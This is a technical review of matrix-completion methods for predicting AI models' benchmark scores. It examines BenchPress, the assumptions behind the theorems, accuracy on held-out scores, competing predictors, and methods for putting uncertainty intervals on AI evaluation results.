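The remaining errors are partly linked to who developed the model. Several Claude models did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, a benchmark with images, while Gemini models tended to do the opposite. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* names this second dimension "Claudiness", and *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* extends the model to four skills. The pattern may reflect real specialisation, but it could also arise if developers test their own models differently.

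### How evenly the factors are spread

The best available evidence on incoherence comes from the loadings in BenchPress. Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled the gaps with a two-factor fit, standardised the columns and computed the singular value decomposition. The first factor ranks models by overall capability, and all 133 benchmarks have loadings of the same sign, ranging from 0.042 to 0.097. If they were equal, each would be 0.087. For this factor alone, the benchmarks' incoherence parameter is therefore

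$$\mu=133\times0.097^2\approx1.25 ,$$

close to the minimum of 1.

This is weak evidence that the table as a whole is incoherent. A benchmark can enter the table with as few as eight scores, and the two-factor fit then fills in the other 76. Those 76 filled-in scores don't reflect any skill specific to that benchmark. Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked the first factor against only the reported scores and found that 131 of the 133 benchmarks correlate positively with it, which confirms the signs of the loadings but not their sizes.

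Standardising also limits how uneven a large factor can be. Suppose factor $k$ explains a share $s_k$ of the total variance in a table with $m$ benchmarks. It then explains $m\,s_k\,v_{jk}^2$ of the variance of benchmark $j$, where $v_{jk}$ is the loading. This cannot exceed 1, so

$$m\,v_{jk}^2\le\frac1{s_k} .$$

A factor that explains 80% of the variance has a $\mu$ of at most 1.25, whatever the benchmarks measure. For a factor that explains 10%, the limit is 10. The $\mu$ for the two factors together could be as high as 5.

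The first factor also matters least for matrix completion. A constant accounts for at least 92% of the sum of its squared loadings, so unpenalised model offsets can absorb nearly all of the factor. The nuclear norm is used to estimate the second factor and any later ones, for which nobody has published a comparable range of loadings.

The available evidence about the second factor is concerning. The factor contrasts long-context and coding benchmarks with agentic search and competition mathematics. MRCR v1 is at one end, a long-context test whose strongest correlation with any other benchmark is only 0.68, the second-lowest such value in the table. The five benchmarks at the other end include two mathematics contests from 2026, so the factor may partly reflect which models were available when each benchmark came out.

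Coherence is highest when only one benchmark measures a skill. For that factor alone, $\mu$ would be 133, and if two benchmarks measured it equally, $\mu$ would be about 67. If a skill typically moves scores on a single benchmark by 5 points, ignoring it adds a root-mean-square error of only 0.4 points over the whole table, but predictions for that benchmark leave the skill out completely.

The models' side of the table needs the same check, but no published figure exists for it. If two factors each follow a normal distribution across 84 models, the most extreme model typically gives a $\mu$ of about 4.8. A trait shared equally by the 11 Anthropic models in BenchPress, and by no others, would have a $\mu$ of 7.6. Setting $\mu=1$ in a theorem therefore makes its guarantee look stronger than it would be at these values.

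### Checking the theorems on BenchPress

The table below applies the main conditions to the filtered BenchPress table from May, assuming two factors. It uses $n=84$ for theorems about $n$ by $n$ tables and sets $\mu$, $\kappa$ and all unspecified constants to 1. The row on recovery by any method gives a necessary condition for square tables, and its range covers $n=84$ and $n=133$. The later rows give sufficient conditions or assumptions.

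| Condition | Requirement | BenchPress | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| More scores than free parameters | More than 430 scores | 2,604 scores | Yes |
| Recovery by any method (Candès and Tao) | Fill rate of about 4% to 6% | 23.3% | Yes |
| Exact recovery (Recht), without the constant of 32 | About 13,500 scores | 2,604 scores in 11,172 cells | No |
| Average error below that of predicting zero (Koltchinskii and colleagues) | About 52,000 scores | 2,604 scores | No |
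| Error in the worst cell (Chen, Chi and colleagues) | About 350 scores per model | 31 per model | No |
| Confidence intervals (Chen, Fan and colleagues) | About 700 scores per model | 31 per model | No |
| Size and shape of the table (Choi and Yuan, condition ii) | About 62,000 must be far below the square of the smaller dimension | 7,056 | No |
| Number of gaps in one fit (Choi and Yuan, condition iii) | Far below 42 | 8,568 | No |
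| Uniform random sampling | Equal propensities | Popular models and benchmarks have more scores | No |
| Equal, independent noise | One variance for all cells | Varies with test length and set-up | No |

Four of these theorems require more scores than there are cells, either per row or in total. For the larger BenchPress table from August, which has 129 models and 253 benchmarks, Recht's expression without its constant gives about 29,600 scores. That is less than the table's 32,637 cells but still six times the 4,905 scores it contains.

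More realistic values of $\kappa$ widen the gaps. The only estimates so far come from small complete blocks and range from 2.5 to 3.8. They are probably too low, because noise inflates the second singular value. At $\kappa=2.5$, the factor of $\kappa^4$ in Choi and Yuan's condition (ii) multiplies its left side by 39, to 2.4 million. The factor of $\kappa^8$ in the condition of Chen, Fan and colleagues multiplies the required number of scores by about 1,500.

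Removing model offsets would take out most of the first factor. If only one factor remained, $\kappa$ would be 1, but it would be much weaker relative to the noise. Chen, Fan and colleagues also require the weakest factor to be strong enough relative to the noise. With two factors and BenchPress's fill rate, that factor's typical contribution to a score must be at least 1.1 times the noise if $\kappa=1$, and about 44 times the noise if $\kappa=2.5$.

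The noise in BenchPress varies widely between scores. At a score of 50%, sampling error alone has a standard deviation of about 14 points on MathArena Apex, which has 12 questions, and 0.3 points on SuperGPQA, which has 26,529. The logit scale helps with bounded scores but makes the noise more uneven. On that scale, a model scoring 95% has 2.3 times the sampling error of a model scoring 50% on the same benchmark.

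Errors are probably also correlated. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite differences of more than 5 points between testing programs for the same benchmark. If a developer's program raised the scores of its 11 models by 5 points on 21 coding benchmarks, the shared errors would form a block with a singular value of 76. Independent noise with a standard deviation of 2 points would have a largest singular value of about 41 in a complete 84 by 133 table. An analyst could therefore easily mistake the shared error for a capability.

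When a sufficient condition fails, the theorem no longer applies, but the estimator may still work. In simulations by Chen, Fan and colleagues, for example, confidence intervals had nearly correct coverage in tables that failed the paper's condition. Of the conditions above, only the parameter count and Candès and Tao's lower bound could rule out recovery, and BenchPress meets both when $\mu=1$.

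However, the lower bound on the fill rate grows in proportion to $\mu$, and it reaches BenchPress's 23.3% once $\mu$ is about 4 to 6. Two normally distributed factors would already put $\mu$ for the models' side in that range. Above that range, no method could reliably recover every table with that rank and incoherence from uniformly sampled entries.

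## How well completion predicts hidden AI scores

BenchPress fails most of the theorems' conditions, so the evidence for its accuracy has to come from held-out tests.

### The nuclear norm on BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared twelve prediction methods on their filtered table from May 2026. They hid half of each model's scores, predicted them from the rest, and repeated this with three folds for each of 10 random seeds. They also tried seven transformations of the scores. The results below are for standardised scores on the logit scale.

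| Method | Median percentage error | Hidden scores it could predict |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on similar models | 7.75% | 72% |
| Rank-2 factorisation with additive effects | 7.77% | 100% |
| Regression on similar benchmarks | 7.95% | 79% |
| Rank-2 Soft-Impute, without shrinkage | 8.49% | 100% |
| Average of the nearest models | 9.40% | 100% |
| Small neural network | 9.65% | 100% |
| Nuclear norm | 10.97% | 100% |
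| Model mean | 11.83% | 100% |
| Probabilistic matrix factorisation (PMF) | 13.07% | 100% |
| Benchmark mean | 15.56% | 100% |

A prediction of 55 for a true score of 50 has a percentage error of 10%, so a 5-point miss counts for more on hard benchmarks than on easy ones. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the rank-2 factorisation for BenchPress because the two regression methods leave some cells blank. Its median error was 4.63 points, compared with 10.04 points for the benchmark mean.

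The model mean baseline predicts the model's average standardised score, which is equivalent to using only the additive effects in the chosen method. The two factors therefore account for the fall from 11.83% to 7.77%. Part of that gain may come from correcting errors caused by centring on the observed scores, rather than from measuring capabilities.

### Why the nuclear norm came out behind

The nuclear norm beat both simple averages but trailed the chosen method by 3.2 percentage points. The chosen method uses the same penalty in its factored form, but it keeps the offsets outside the penalty and allows only two factors. It also uses a much smaller $\lambda$, 0.1 compared with 5.0 on the same scale. Because of these differences, the gap does not show that convexity hurts performance.

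With half the scores hidden, 11.7% of the table is filled. If the gaps were evenly scattered, a penalty of 5.0 would lower each large singular value by roughly $5/0.117=43$. If general ability explains 80% of the variance in the standardised table, its singular value is about 95. The baseline also penalises general ability, so it would shrink the estimated differences in ability between models by about 45%, predicting scores that are too low for strong models and too high for weak ones.

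A much smaller penalty would avoid this but let noise through. If the noise has half the standard deviation of a benchmark's scores, the largest singular value of the noise on the observed cells is about 3.5, and $\lambda$ should be at least that large. The baseline relies on $\lambda$ alone to both control noise and preserve general ability. The chosen method captures general ability in its offsets and discards most of the noise by allowing at most two factors, so it can use a penalty that lowers the singular values by less than 1. With the limit on factors in place, the exact penalty hardly matters. In the tuning runs, the error was 9.3% at $\lambda=0.01$, 8.9% at 0.1 and 9.4% at 1.0.

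The tuning also put the baseline at a disadvantage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried penalties of 0.1, 0.5, 1.0 and 5.0, and the largest worked best for all seven transformations, so the best value may lie above the range they searched. They also chose the penalty using fits to only about a third of the training scores. The penalty needed to suppress noise grows with the square root of the fill rate, so by that rule the penalty should be about 1.7 times as large for the full training set.

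Two other rows of the table help to separate the causes. PMF has the same factored penalty and non-convex search as the chosen method, but no offsets, and it did worse than the nuclear norm, so non-convexity alone is no advantage. Rank-2 Soft-Impute also has no model offsets, but it caps the rank instead of shrinking the singular values. Its error was 8.49%, much closer to the chosen method's 7.77% than to the nuclear norm's 10.97%, which suggests that shrinking general ability caused most of the nuclear norm's extra error. The comparison isn't clean, because the methods also differ in tuning and the chosen method averages ten fits from random starting points.

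A fair comparison would use the same transformation, the same hidden scores and the same jointly fitted, unpenalized offsets. It would also cover a range of $\lambda$ wide enough for the error to rise at both ends. The analyst could then change one thing at a time, first the limit on the number of factors and then the shrinkage, which can be removed by refitting the singular values. Both versions should average the same number of fits, although a convex problem solved to convergence gives the same predictions from every starting point. The published results do not show whether a nuclear-norm fit set up this way would match 7.77%.

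### Predicting models released later

Hiding half of a model's scores still leaves many to predict from, but a new release may have only a few. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore took 27 models, from DeepSeek-R1 to GPT-5.1, and predicted each one's hidden scores using only models released before it and some of its own scores, revealed at random. The median error was 9.20 points with 1 score revealed, 4.83 with 5 and 2.57 with 10.

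The last figure makes the method look more accurate than it is, because the revealed scores count as predictions with zero error. Grok 3 Beta has 21 scores in the table. When 10 of them are known, the median of the 21 errors is the smallest of the 11 errors on hidden scores, reported as 0.5 points. A typical target has 34 scores, so the median lies between the seventh and eighth smallest of the 24 errors on hidden scores. The zeros matter less for models with many scores, as the following breakdown of the published results shows.

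| Target models | 1 known score | 5 known scores | 10 known scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 27 | 9.2 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| 7 models with 21 to 25 scores | 9.9 | 4.8 | 1.3 |
| 3 models with 65 to 79 scores | 9.1 | 5.3 | 4.2 |

With ten known scores, it is therefore safer to expect an error of 4 to 6 points than 2.6. Even this may be optimistic for a model on its release day, because the test excludes newer models but can still include scores that older models received after the target model came out.

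Zeng and Papailiopoulos also searched for the five benchmarks that best predict the rest. GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, Codeforces, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1 gave a median error of 3.93 points. The five known scores again count as exact in that median, and the search used the same table that supplied the test scores. They warn against reading the result as an estimate for future models.

For choosing between models, their order may matter more than their scores. In the test that hid half of each model's scores, the completed table correctly ranked 83.8% of model pairs with at least one hidden score on a typical benchmark. Among those pairs, it correctly ranked 92.1% of the ones whose true scores differed by 5 points or more.

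Zeng and Papailiopoulos also asked GPT-5.5 to predict the hidden scores from the target's known scores and those of five similar models. Its median error was 4.70 points with the names removed, about the same as BenchPress's, and fell to 3.50 when the names were visible. GPT-5.5 may have used what it knows about the models and benchmarks to make better estimates, but it may also have seen some of the hidden scores in training, and we can't tell which from this test.

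### Other tables, and what raises the error

The chosen method also worked on two tables from other sources, one from HELM and one from Every Eval Ever, a community repository of evaluation results. The filtered Every Eval Ever table has 653 models, 498 benchmarks and a fill rate of 7.7%.

| Table | BenchPress method | Benchmark median | Reduction in error |
|---|---|---|---|
| HELM | 2.87 points | 4.12 points | 30% |
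| Every Eval Ever | 2.89 points | 7.00 points | 59% |

These tests did not include the nuclear norm or the model mean. They show that a model's known scores help predict its other scores, but not how much of that help comes from factors beyond general ability. On the August 2026 version of BenchPress's own table, the method had a median error of 4.43 points, slightly lower than in May.

Accuracy varies widely within a table. On BenchPress, the error was about 40 times as large for the least predictable model as for the most predictable one. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested sixteen possible causes, partly by removing data and measuring the change. Eight had a clear effect on both percentage error and error in points after a correction for the number of tests.

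| Error is higher when the benchmark ... | Error is higher when the model ... |
|---|---|
| has widely spread scores | has few known scores |
| has few known scores | has low scores |
| has no closely correlated benchmark in the table | is not a reasoning model |
| | has no closely correlated model in the table |
| | is much newer than the models used for fitting |

On 23 well-covered benchmarks, the median error fell from 5.83 points with 5 known scores to 4.69 with 20. Removing all other benchmarks in the same category made no clear difference, so a mathematics score can be predictable without other mathematics scores. Removing the developer's other models had no clear effect either, but one of the two tests narrowly missed the significance threshold (p = 0.011 against 0.01), so this is weak evidence that similarity between a developer's models does not matter.

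Stricter filtering also makes the results look better. With no minimum number of scores per model or benchmark, the median error was 4.92 points. Requiring at least 15 scores per model and 16 per benchmark lowered it to 3.83, but left only 53 models and 53 benchmarks to predict.

### A Gaussian predictor

Smola tested Soft-Impute with its nuclear-norm penalty against a predictor that has no explicit factors. The rival treats a model's standardised scores as a draw from a multivariate normal distribution. If $O$ is the set of known benchmarks and $U$ the set of unknown ones, it predicts

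$$\hat z_U=R_{UO}\,(R_{OO}+0.01\,I)^{-1}z_O ,$$

where $R$ contains the correlations between benchmarks, estimated from other models. With one known benchmark that has a correlation of 0.8 with the target, a model 2 standard deviations above average on the first gets a prediction of about 1.6 on the second.

Smola held out a tenth of the models at a time and revealed their scores on five selected benchmarks. The table gives $R^2$, the share of squared error removed compared with predicting each benchmark's average, so 0 means no improvement and 1 means perfect prediction.

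| Data | Gaussian predictor | Soft-Impute | Limited rank, no shrinkage |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.919 | 0.792 | 0.900 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.767 | 0.691 | 0.716 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.614 | 0.448 | 0.564 |
| Older BenchPress table | 0.053 | 0.179 | 0.022 |

Soft-Impute was significantly worse than the Gaussian predictor on the first three tables. Smola tuned Soft-Impute's penalty on held-out training models, so a narrow search is a less likely explanation here. Uneven shrinkage could explain the result, because the test models have few known scores and the penalty shrinks their factors more. In the factored form, the fit estimates each model's factors by a penalised regression on its known scores. Suppose one factor has equal loadings on all 57 MMLU subjects, and $\lambda$ is 2% of the fitted singular value. A model with all 57 scores then has its factor shrunk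 by 2%, but a model with only five has it shrunk by 19%, because the penalty is the same and there is much less data to offset it.

On the sparse BenchPress table, the order reversed and Soft-Impute did best of the three. Strong shrinkage helps when the estimated patterns are mostly noise. But the difference between Soft-Impute and the Gaussian predictor was 0.126, with a 95% interval from −0.102 to 0.354, so it could be due to chance.

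Differences in the tests and error measures may help explain why one result is an $R^2$ of only 0.053 and the other is a median error of 4.6 points on BenchPress. Smola used the older, smaller table, with at most five known scores for each new model, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept half of each model's scores, about 15 on average. A few very large errors can also bring $R^2$ down to zero, but their size doesn't affect the median. The median is enough for someone who wants a rough idea of a typical score, but squared error also matters to someone for whom a large miss would have serious consequences.

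The choice of measure may also explain why the logit scale helped in one study but not the other. Using the logit scale reduced the BenchPress method's median percentage error from 8.25% to 7.77%, but in Smola's test on the pooled leaderboards, it lowered the Gaussian predictor's $R^2$ from 0.614 to 0.486.

### Progress and unfamiliar models

Rapid progress can make predictions for newer models look better than they are. If every new model scores 20 points above the old average, a method that predicts the old average plus 20 points for all of them gets a high $R^2$ without distinguishing between any two. Smola therefore also measured errors against the new models' own average. On later releases in HELM Lite, a smaller version of HELM, $R^2$ fell from 0.718 to 0.371. On Epoch AI's data, with models from 2025 onwards as the new ones, it fell from 0.635 to −0.963, and no method was better than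 predicting the new models' average. Nobody knows that average in advance, so the original $R^2$ still measures what a user would gain over predicting the old averages, but it does not show whether the method can tell new models apart.

Unfamiliar model families cause a similar loss of accuracy. When Smola left out one family of text-embedding models at a time, the average $R^2$ was 0.621, compared with 0.767 when the left-out models were chosen at random. It ranged from 0.318 for Jina AI's models to 0.868 for Minish Lab's. On MMLU the loss was only 0.02, though some fine-tuned relatives of the left-out models probably stayed in the training data under names that did not reveal their origin.

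*How benchmark prediction from fewer data misses the mark* (Zhang, Dorner and Hardt, 2025) reports the same weakness in a related task, estimating a model's result on a whole benchmark from a small subset of its questions. The paper compares 11 methods. Predictions were reliable only for models that performed similarly to those already seen, and accuracy fell when new models outperformed the old ones. A random sample of questions combined with a regression beat most of the more elaborate methods. Question-level and benchmark-level prediction fail in the same circumstances, so a better completion algorithm may not make up for how little information the table has about kinds of models that are not yet in it.

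### A network trained on synthetic tables

Saha, Feitelberg and colleagues (2026) present a newer approach, MatrixFormer, in *Unifying matrix completion across domains with a synthetically pretrained foundation model*. This neural network has about 78 million parameters and learned to complete tables by training on more than a million synthetic ones. These included low-rank tables, some of whose gaps depended on the hidden values. MatrixFormer completes a new table in one pass, with no further training and no $\lambda$ to choose.

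They tested it on Smola's four tables against the Gaussian predictor, again holding out a tenth of the models at a time. The root-mean-square errors below, measured after revealing up to 15 scores per model, are in units of each benchmark's standard deviation.

| Data | MatrixFormer | Gaussian predictor |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU subjects | 0.290 | 0.271 |
| Text-embedding tasks | 0.405 | 0.401 |
| Nine pooled leaderboards | 0.608 | 0.717 |
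| Older BenchPress table | 0.907 | 1.179 |

MatrixFormer did better on the two sparse tables, and the gap was largest on BenchPress, where the Gaussian predictor was about as inaccurate as the benchmark averages. On the pooled leaderboards, much of the advantage came from a single fold. In that fold, one revealed benchmark had scores for only two of the models used for fitting, and a held-out model scored 15 standard deviations above their average. Without that fold, the errors were 0.602 and 0.637.

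Saha and colleagues did not run Soft-Impute on the AI tables, so there is no direct comparison between MatrixFormer and the nuclear norm on that data. MatrixFormer's error on BenchPress is also large, at 0.907 standard deviations, which makes its predictions a poor basis for deciding to skip a test, even if they beat the alternative.

### Scores that nobody reported

In all of these tests, the researchers could hide only scores that someone had reported, so the error on unreported scores remains unmeasured. Unreported scores make up more than three quarters of the cells in the filtered BenchPress table. Saha and colleagues likewise exclude cells that were empty to begin with, because there is nothing to compare the predictions with.

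Predicting randomly hidden scores is probably easier than filling the real gaps, even without selective reporting, partly because models with more scores supply more of the test cells. Claude Sonnet 4.5 has 79 scores in BenchPress, so it supplies over five times as many test cells as a model with the minimum of 15. But it has only 54 empty cells, compared with 118 for the other model. Since errors are higher for models and benchmarks with few scores, an average over hidden scores gives too little weight to the hard cases.

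Scores hidden at random should also be easier to predict than scores that are really missing, because a closely related score is more often available. For example, BenchPress has separate columns for Humanity's Last Exam and its text-only version. When half of a model's scores are hidden at random, one of these two often remains visible and helps to predict the other, but a developer who never ran the exam leaves both cells empty. In BenchPress's own tests, removing closely correlated benchmarks raised the prediction error.

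Reweighting could correct for popularity, but not for a developer's decision to withhold a score because of its value. If a method predicts 60% for a model on a coding benchmark, but the developer measured 40% and did not publish the result, held-out tests will miss the 20-point error. If developers tend to withhold results that are worse than others would expect, the predictions will be too high on average in the cells that the tests leave out.

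Published scores have a similar problem. If a developer publishes the best of several runs, an accurate prediction of that score will be inflated too. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say that their method predicts the score that would be reported publicly, which may differ from the result of a controlled test under fixed conditions.

An evaluator could measure the prediction error on missing scores by recording predictions for a random sample of empty cells, then running those tests. The results would also help reveal selective reporting. A sample of 100 cells would estimate the share of predictions within 5 points of the true score to within about 10 percentage points.

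### Accurate predictions from the wrong factors

Even perfect prediction would not establish what the factors are, because different choices of axes can produce the same scores. The invented example below gives two explanations for the scores of three models. All numbers are in points relative to the offsets.

| Model | Explanation 1: mathematics skill | Explanation 1: programming skill | Explanation 2: general skill | Explanation 2: programming bonus |
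|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 6 | 2 | 6 | −4 |
| Q | 2 | 6 | 2 | 4 |
| R | −8 | −8 | −8 | 0 |

The benchmarks have these loadings:

| Benchmark | Explanation 1 | Explanation 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | (1, 0) | (1, 0) |
| Programming | (0, 1) | (1, 1) |
| Mixed | (½, ½) | (1, ½) |

For model P on the mixed benchmark, the first explanation gives $\tfrac12\times6+\tfrac12\times2=4$, and the second gives $6-\tfrac12\times4=4$. The two explanations also give the same scores in the other eight cells, so no held-out test can distinguish between them.

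But the two explanations differ on what would happen if a developer improved a model. Raising the first factor by 1 point adds nothing to the programming score under the first explanation and adds 1 point under the second. Training a model on mathematics alone could help to decide between them. The nuclear-norm penalty does not settle the question, because it favours factors and loadings with small squared entries for mathematical convenience, not because of evidence about how AI models work.

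In the BenchPress comparison on real data, regression on similar models, regression on similar benchmarks and GPT-5.5 without names all had median percentage errors between 7.7% and 8%, close to that of the rank-2 factorisation. None of these three methods estimates a latent capability, so an error of that size is not evidence that the factorisation's two estimated factors are real.

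## Methods that attach uncertainty to AI scores

Testing on held-out scores gives the typical error across many predictions, but someone deciding whether to skip a benchmark needs to know how wrong one prediction could be. The debiased intervals described earlier apply only if scores are missing at random and the analyst knows the rank. Several 2026 methods for putting intervals on low-rank estimates of AI performance rely instead on a statistical model of the data, a random choice of what to test, a record of past errors, or a prior distribution.

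### Votes between two answers

Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun (2026), in *LLM Evaluation as Tensor Completion*, build intervals from votes like those on Chatbot Arena, where users choose between two models' answers. Let $T_{au}$ be the ability of model $a$ in task category $u$, such as mathematics or coding. The chance that a user prefers model $a$ to model $b$ in that category is

$$q=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(T_{au}-T_{bu})}} ,$$

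so a gap of 1 means a 73% chance of winning. Votes reveal only gaps, so the abilities in each category sum to zero by convention. Li and colleagues assume that the table of abilities has low rank. The "tensor" in the title is a table with further dimensions, such as language or user group.

The method can give an interval for one ability, a gap between abilities or a chance of winning. It fits a low-rank table to most of the votes, then corrects the estimate with the residuals of the votes left out. It repeats this with different votes left out until every vote has contributed to a correction, much as Xia and Yuan swap the two halves of their data.

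The information in one vote is $q(1-q)$, where $q$ is the probability that one model beats the other. This is 0.25 for an even match but only 0.018 when the gap is 4, because the stronger model then wins 98% of the time. Li and colleagues derive the smallest variance that any unbiased estimator can have, given the low-rank structure and the comparisons that users made. Their efficient estimator reaches this bound in large samples. However, it must invert an operator that combines the uneven information with the low-rank constraint, and the inversion can magnify errors in single entries. In the worst case the theory allows, the number of votes in a square table must grow faster than the number of cells. Without this magnification, it would only have to grow faster than the number of rows, up to logarithmic factors.

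Score whitening avoids the inversion by dividing each vote's residual by that vote's information, but upsets then add extra noise. If the weaker model wins despite a gap of 4, the divided residual has magnitude 56, compared with 2 for any vote in an even match.

Both versions assume a known rank, bounded abilities and incoherence. They also assume that the probabilities of sampling each possible comparison are all of the same order. Within that limit, inverse-probability weights can correct for uneven sampling. In simulations, estimating these probabilities from the votes worked as well as using the true ones.

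The table below gives the coverage of 95% intervals, with the median standard error in brackets. The simulations had 200 models, 200 categories, five factors and 60,000 votes. The Arena data had 30 models, 10 categories and 81,150 votes, and each fit used 20% of those votes.

| Data and target | Separate fit per category | Efficient | Whitened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated, one ability | – | 94.2% (0.377) | 94.0% (0.481) |
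| Simulated, chance of winning | – | 89.0% (0.121) | 91.4% (0.154) |
| Arena, ability of Gemini 2.5 Pro in mathematics | 99.8% (0.274) | 93.0% (0.163) | 98.6% (0.523) |
| Arena, its chance of beating Claude Opus 4 in mathematics | 95.4% (0.061) | 95.4% (0.052) | 98.6% (0.170) |

For Gemini's ability, the efficient estimator's standard error was 40% smaller than that of a separate fit, while whitening nearly doubled it. The true abilities of real models are unknown, so Li and colleagues treated separate fits to all the votes as the truth. The Arena coverage therefore measures agreement with another estimate that is based partly on the same votes.

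### From gaps to ranks

In *Low Rank for Rank*, the same three researchers (Li, Simchi-Levi and Sun, 2026) also put intervals on a model's rank within a category. They first estimate the table of abilities by minimizing the logistic loss on the votes plus a nuclear-norm penalty on the table. This estimate is accurate on average, but one badly estimated ability near the cut-off can change a top-ten list. They therefore keep the estimated category patterns and refit each model's factors on a second set of votes, then refit each category's loadings on a third set. Their theory bounds the largest error in the refitted table.

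A model's rank depends on its gaps to all its competitors. With 29 competitors and independent errors, the interval for each gap would have to extend 3.1 standard errors either side of the estimate, instead of 1.96, for all 29 intervals to contain the true gaps 95% of the time. Because the errors are correlated, Li and colleagues simulate the largest error using the estimated correlations and set the interval width from its 95th percentile.

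If these intervals show that 2 competitors are better than a model and 22 are worse, but leave 5 undecided, the model's rank is between 3 and 8. It is certified as one of the top ten, but it may or may not be in the top five.

In simulations with 50 models, 50 categories and 16,000 votes, the rank intervals always contained the true rank, but they were 36.7 ranks wide on average. They correctly determined whether a model was in the top ten in 29% of cases, compared with 8% when fitting each category separately. Sharing information between categories helps most when votes are scarce. On 20% of the Arena votes, the method certified Gemini 2.5 Pro as a top-ten model in mathematics in 22% of trials, while separate fits never did. With all the votes, both methods always certified it, and separate fits gave a narrower interval (6.1 ranks, compared with 7.4).

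The inference theory also assumes that the evaluator assigned the comparisons at random with known probabilities. On a public platform, an analyst would have to estimate those probabilities, which adds an error that the basic theorem does not account for.

### Intervals that depend on the chosen benchmarks

Karuturi and colleagues work with ordinary scores and give an interval for a model's score on a task it has not taken. Suppose an evaluator runs the model on $k$ tasks, and let $W_B$ be the matrix of their loadings. Least squares estimates the model's factors from the $k$ scores, and the factors predict its score on any other task with known loadings. The noise in the $k$ scores has a total length of about $\sigma\sqrt k$, and least squares magnifies it by at most one over the smallest singular value of $W_B$. The width of the interval is therefore of order

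$$\frac{\sigma\sqrt{k}}{d_{\min}(W_B)} .$$

For example, suppose there are two factors, mathematics and programming, and the noise is 2 points. If an evaluator runs one benchmark with loadings (1, 0) and another with loadings (0, 1), $d_{\min}$ is 1 and the expression is 2.8 points. If the second benchmark has loadings (1, 0.1) instead, $d_{\min}$ is 0.07 and the expression is 40 points. Both benchmarks then mainly measure mathematics, so the evaluator has to estimate programming ability from a small difference between two noisy scores.

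Karuturi and colleagues choose tasks with a D-optimal criterion, which means maximising the determinant of $W_B^\top W_B$. The determinant is 1 for the first pair of benchmarks and 0.01 for the second. Adding tasks one at a time is guaranteed to reach at least 63% of the best value of their criterion. On a table of 157 models and 86 tasks, choosing tasks this way made the intervals half as wide as choosing them at random, and coverage was within 0.8 percentage points of the intended 95%.

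The expression is better suited to choosing tasks than to setting exact widths. If the evaluator adds a second task with the same loadings for each task already chosen, $\sqrt k$ and $d_{\min}$ both grow by a factor of $\sqrt2$, so the expression doesn't change even though the extra scores reduce the error. It is also an oracle result, which means it assumes the loadings are known.

They also prove that no set with fewer tasks than factors can give an informative guarantee for unseen tasks. At their effective rank, that means at least eight tasks, although BenchPress had a median error of about 4 points with only five benchmarks. The two results are compatible because a guarantee must also hold for tasks that depend on a factor nobody measured, while a median error can be small even if the predictions for those tasks are poor.

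### Running a random sample of prompts

The guarantee in *CollabEval* (Fisch, Deutsch and colleagues, 2026) comes from the evaluator choosing prompts at random. The scores form a table with one row per model and one column per prompt, and older models already have scores on many prompts. To estimate a new model's average score, the evaluator runs it on the sampled prompts, then uses matrix completion to predict its score on every prompt, including the sampled ones.

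Let $J$ be the set of $n$ prompts that the model took out of $N$, and let $\hat Y_j$ be the predicted score on prompt $j$. The estimated average is

$$\hat\theta=\frac1n\sum_{j\in J}Y_j-c\left(\frac1n\sum_{j\in J}\hat Y_j-\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\hat Y_j\right).$$

The bracket estimates how much easier the sampled prompts are than the full set. Suppose a benchmark has ten prompts, and completion predicts a 90% chance of success on five of them and 30% on the other five, an average of 60%. The random sample contains three easy prompts and one hard one, and the model solves only the three easy ones, so its raw score is 75%. The predictions for these four prompts also average 75%, which is 15 points above the full-set average. With $c=1$, subtracting this difference from the raw score gives a corrected estimate of 60%.

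This estimate is unbiased even if the score matrix is not low-rank. The average prediction over a random sample equals, in expectation, the average over the full set, so the bracket averages zero however bad the predictions are. If every prediction in the example were 10 points too low, both terms in the bracket would fall by 10 points and the estimate would still be 60%. Filling in the six missing scores with those predictions instead would give 54%.

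The argument fails if a prompt's own score is used to predict that score. Fisch and colleagues therefore divide the sampled prompts into ten groups and predict each group's scores with those scores hidden. Their intervals also require the predictions to converge as the number of prompts grows.

They set $c$ to the covariance of predicted and actual scores divided by the variance of the predictions. If the predictions are useless, $c$ is close to zero and the estimate is close to the raw average. This choice also undoes uniform shrinkage, because halving every prediction doubles $c$. In large samples the variance is

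$$\frac{\operatorname{Var}(Y)}{n}\left[1-\left(1-\frac nN\right)\rho^2\right],$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between predicted and actual scores. For a model with a true accuracy of 60% that takes 100 of 1,000 prompts, the raw average has a 90% interval of plus or minus 8.1 points. With $\rho=0.7$, the corrected interval is plus or minus 6.0 points, as narrow as if the model had taken 179 prompts.

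Fisch and colleagues tested the method on five datasets, including MMLU and SWE-bench. Coverage was close to the intended 90%. When the new models took only a small share of the prompts, the intervals for their averages were over 20% narrower than those from raw averages. When they took half, the reduction depended on the completion method:

| Completion method | Average reduction in width |
|---|---|
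| Small neural network | 13.5% |
| Truncated singular value decomposition, up to 16 layers | 12.5% |
| Nuclear norm | 10.2% |

Using the nuclear norm therefore reduced precision only slightly here. The prompt-level tables were also less clearly low-rank than tables of benchmark averages, since explaining half of the variance took up to 16 components.

### Intervals from past errors

Zeng and Papailiopoulos attach a trust probability and a 90% interval to each BenchPress prediction. Both are based on how much several prediction methods disagree and on known causes of error, such as having few scores for the model or benchmark. The intervals are conformal, which means that past prediction errors determine their width.

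In the simplest conformal method, an analyst hides 99 known scores, predicts them and sorts the absolute errors. The interval for a new score is its prediction plus or minus the 90th smallest error. If the new error arises in the same way as the other 99, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the order, so the interval contains the new score with at least 90% probability. This guarantee does not require the score matrix to have low rank or the noise to be normal. Because the errors include the noise in reported scores, the interval is for a reported score, not a noise-free true value.

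The 90% coverage is an average over cells, so intervals of a single width could contain 99% of one model's scores and 60% of another's. Dividing each error by its predicted size before sorting gives wider intervals for cells that look hard to predict, which is why reliability signals are useful.

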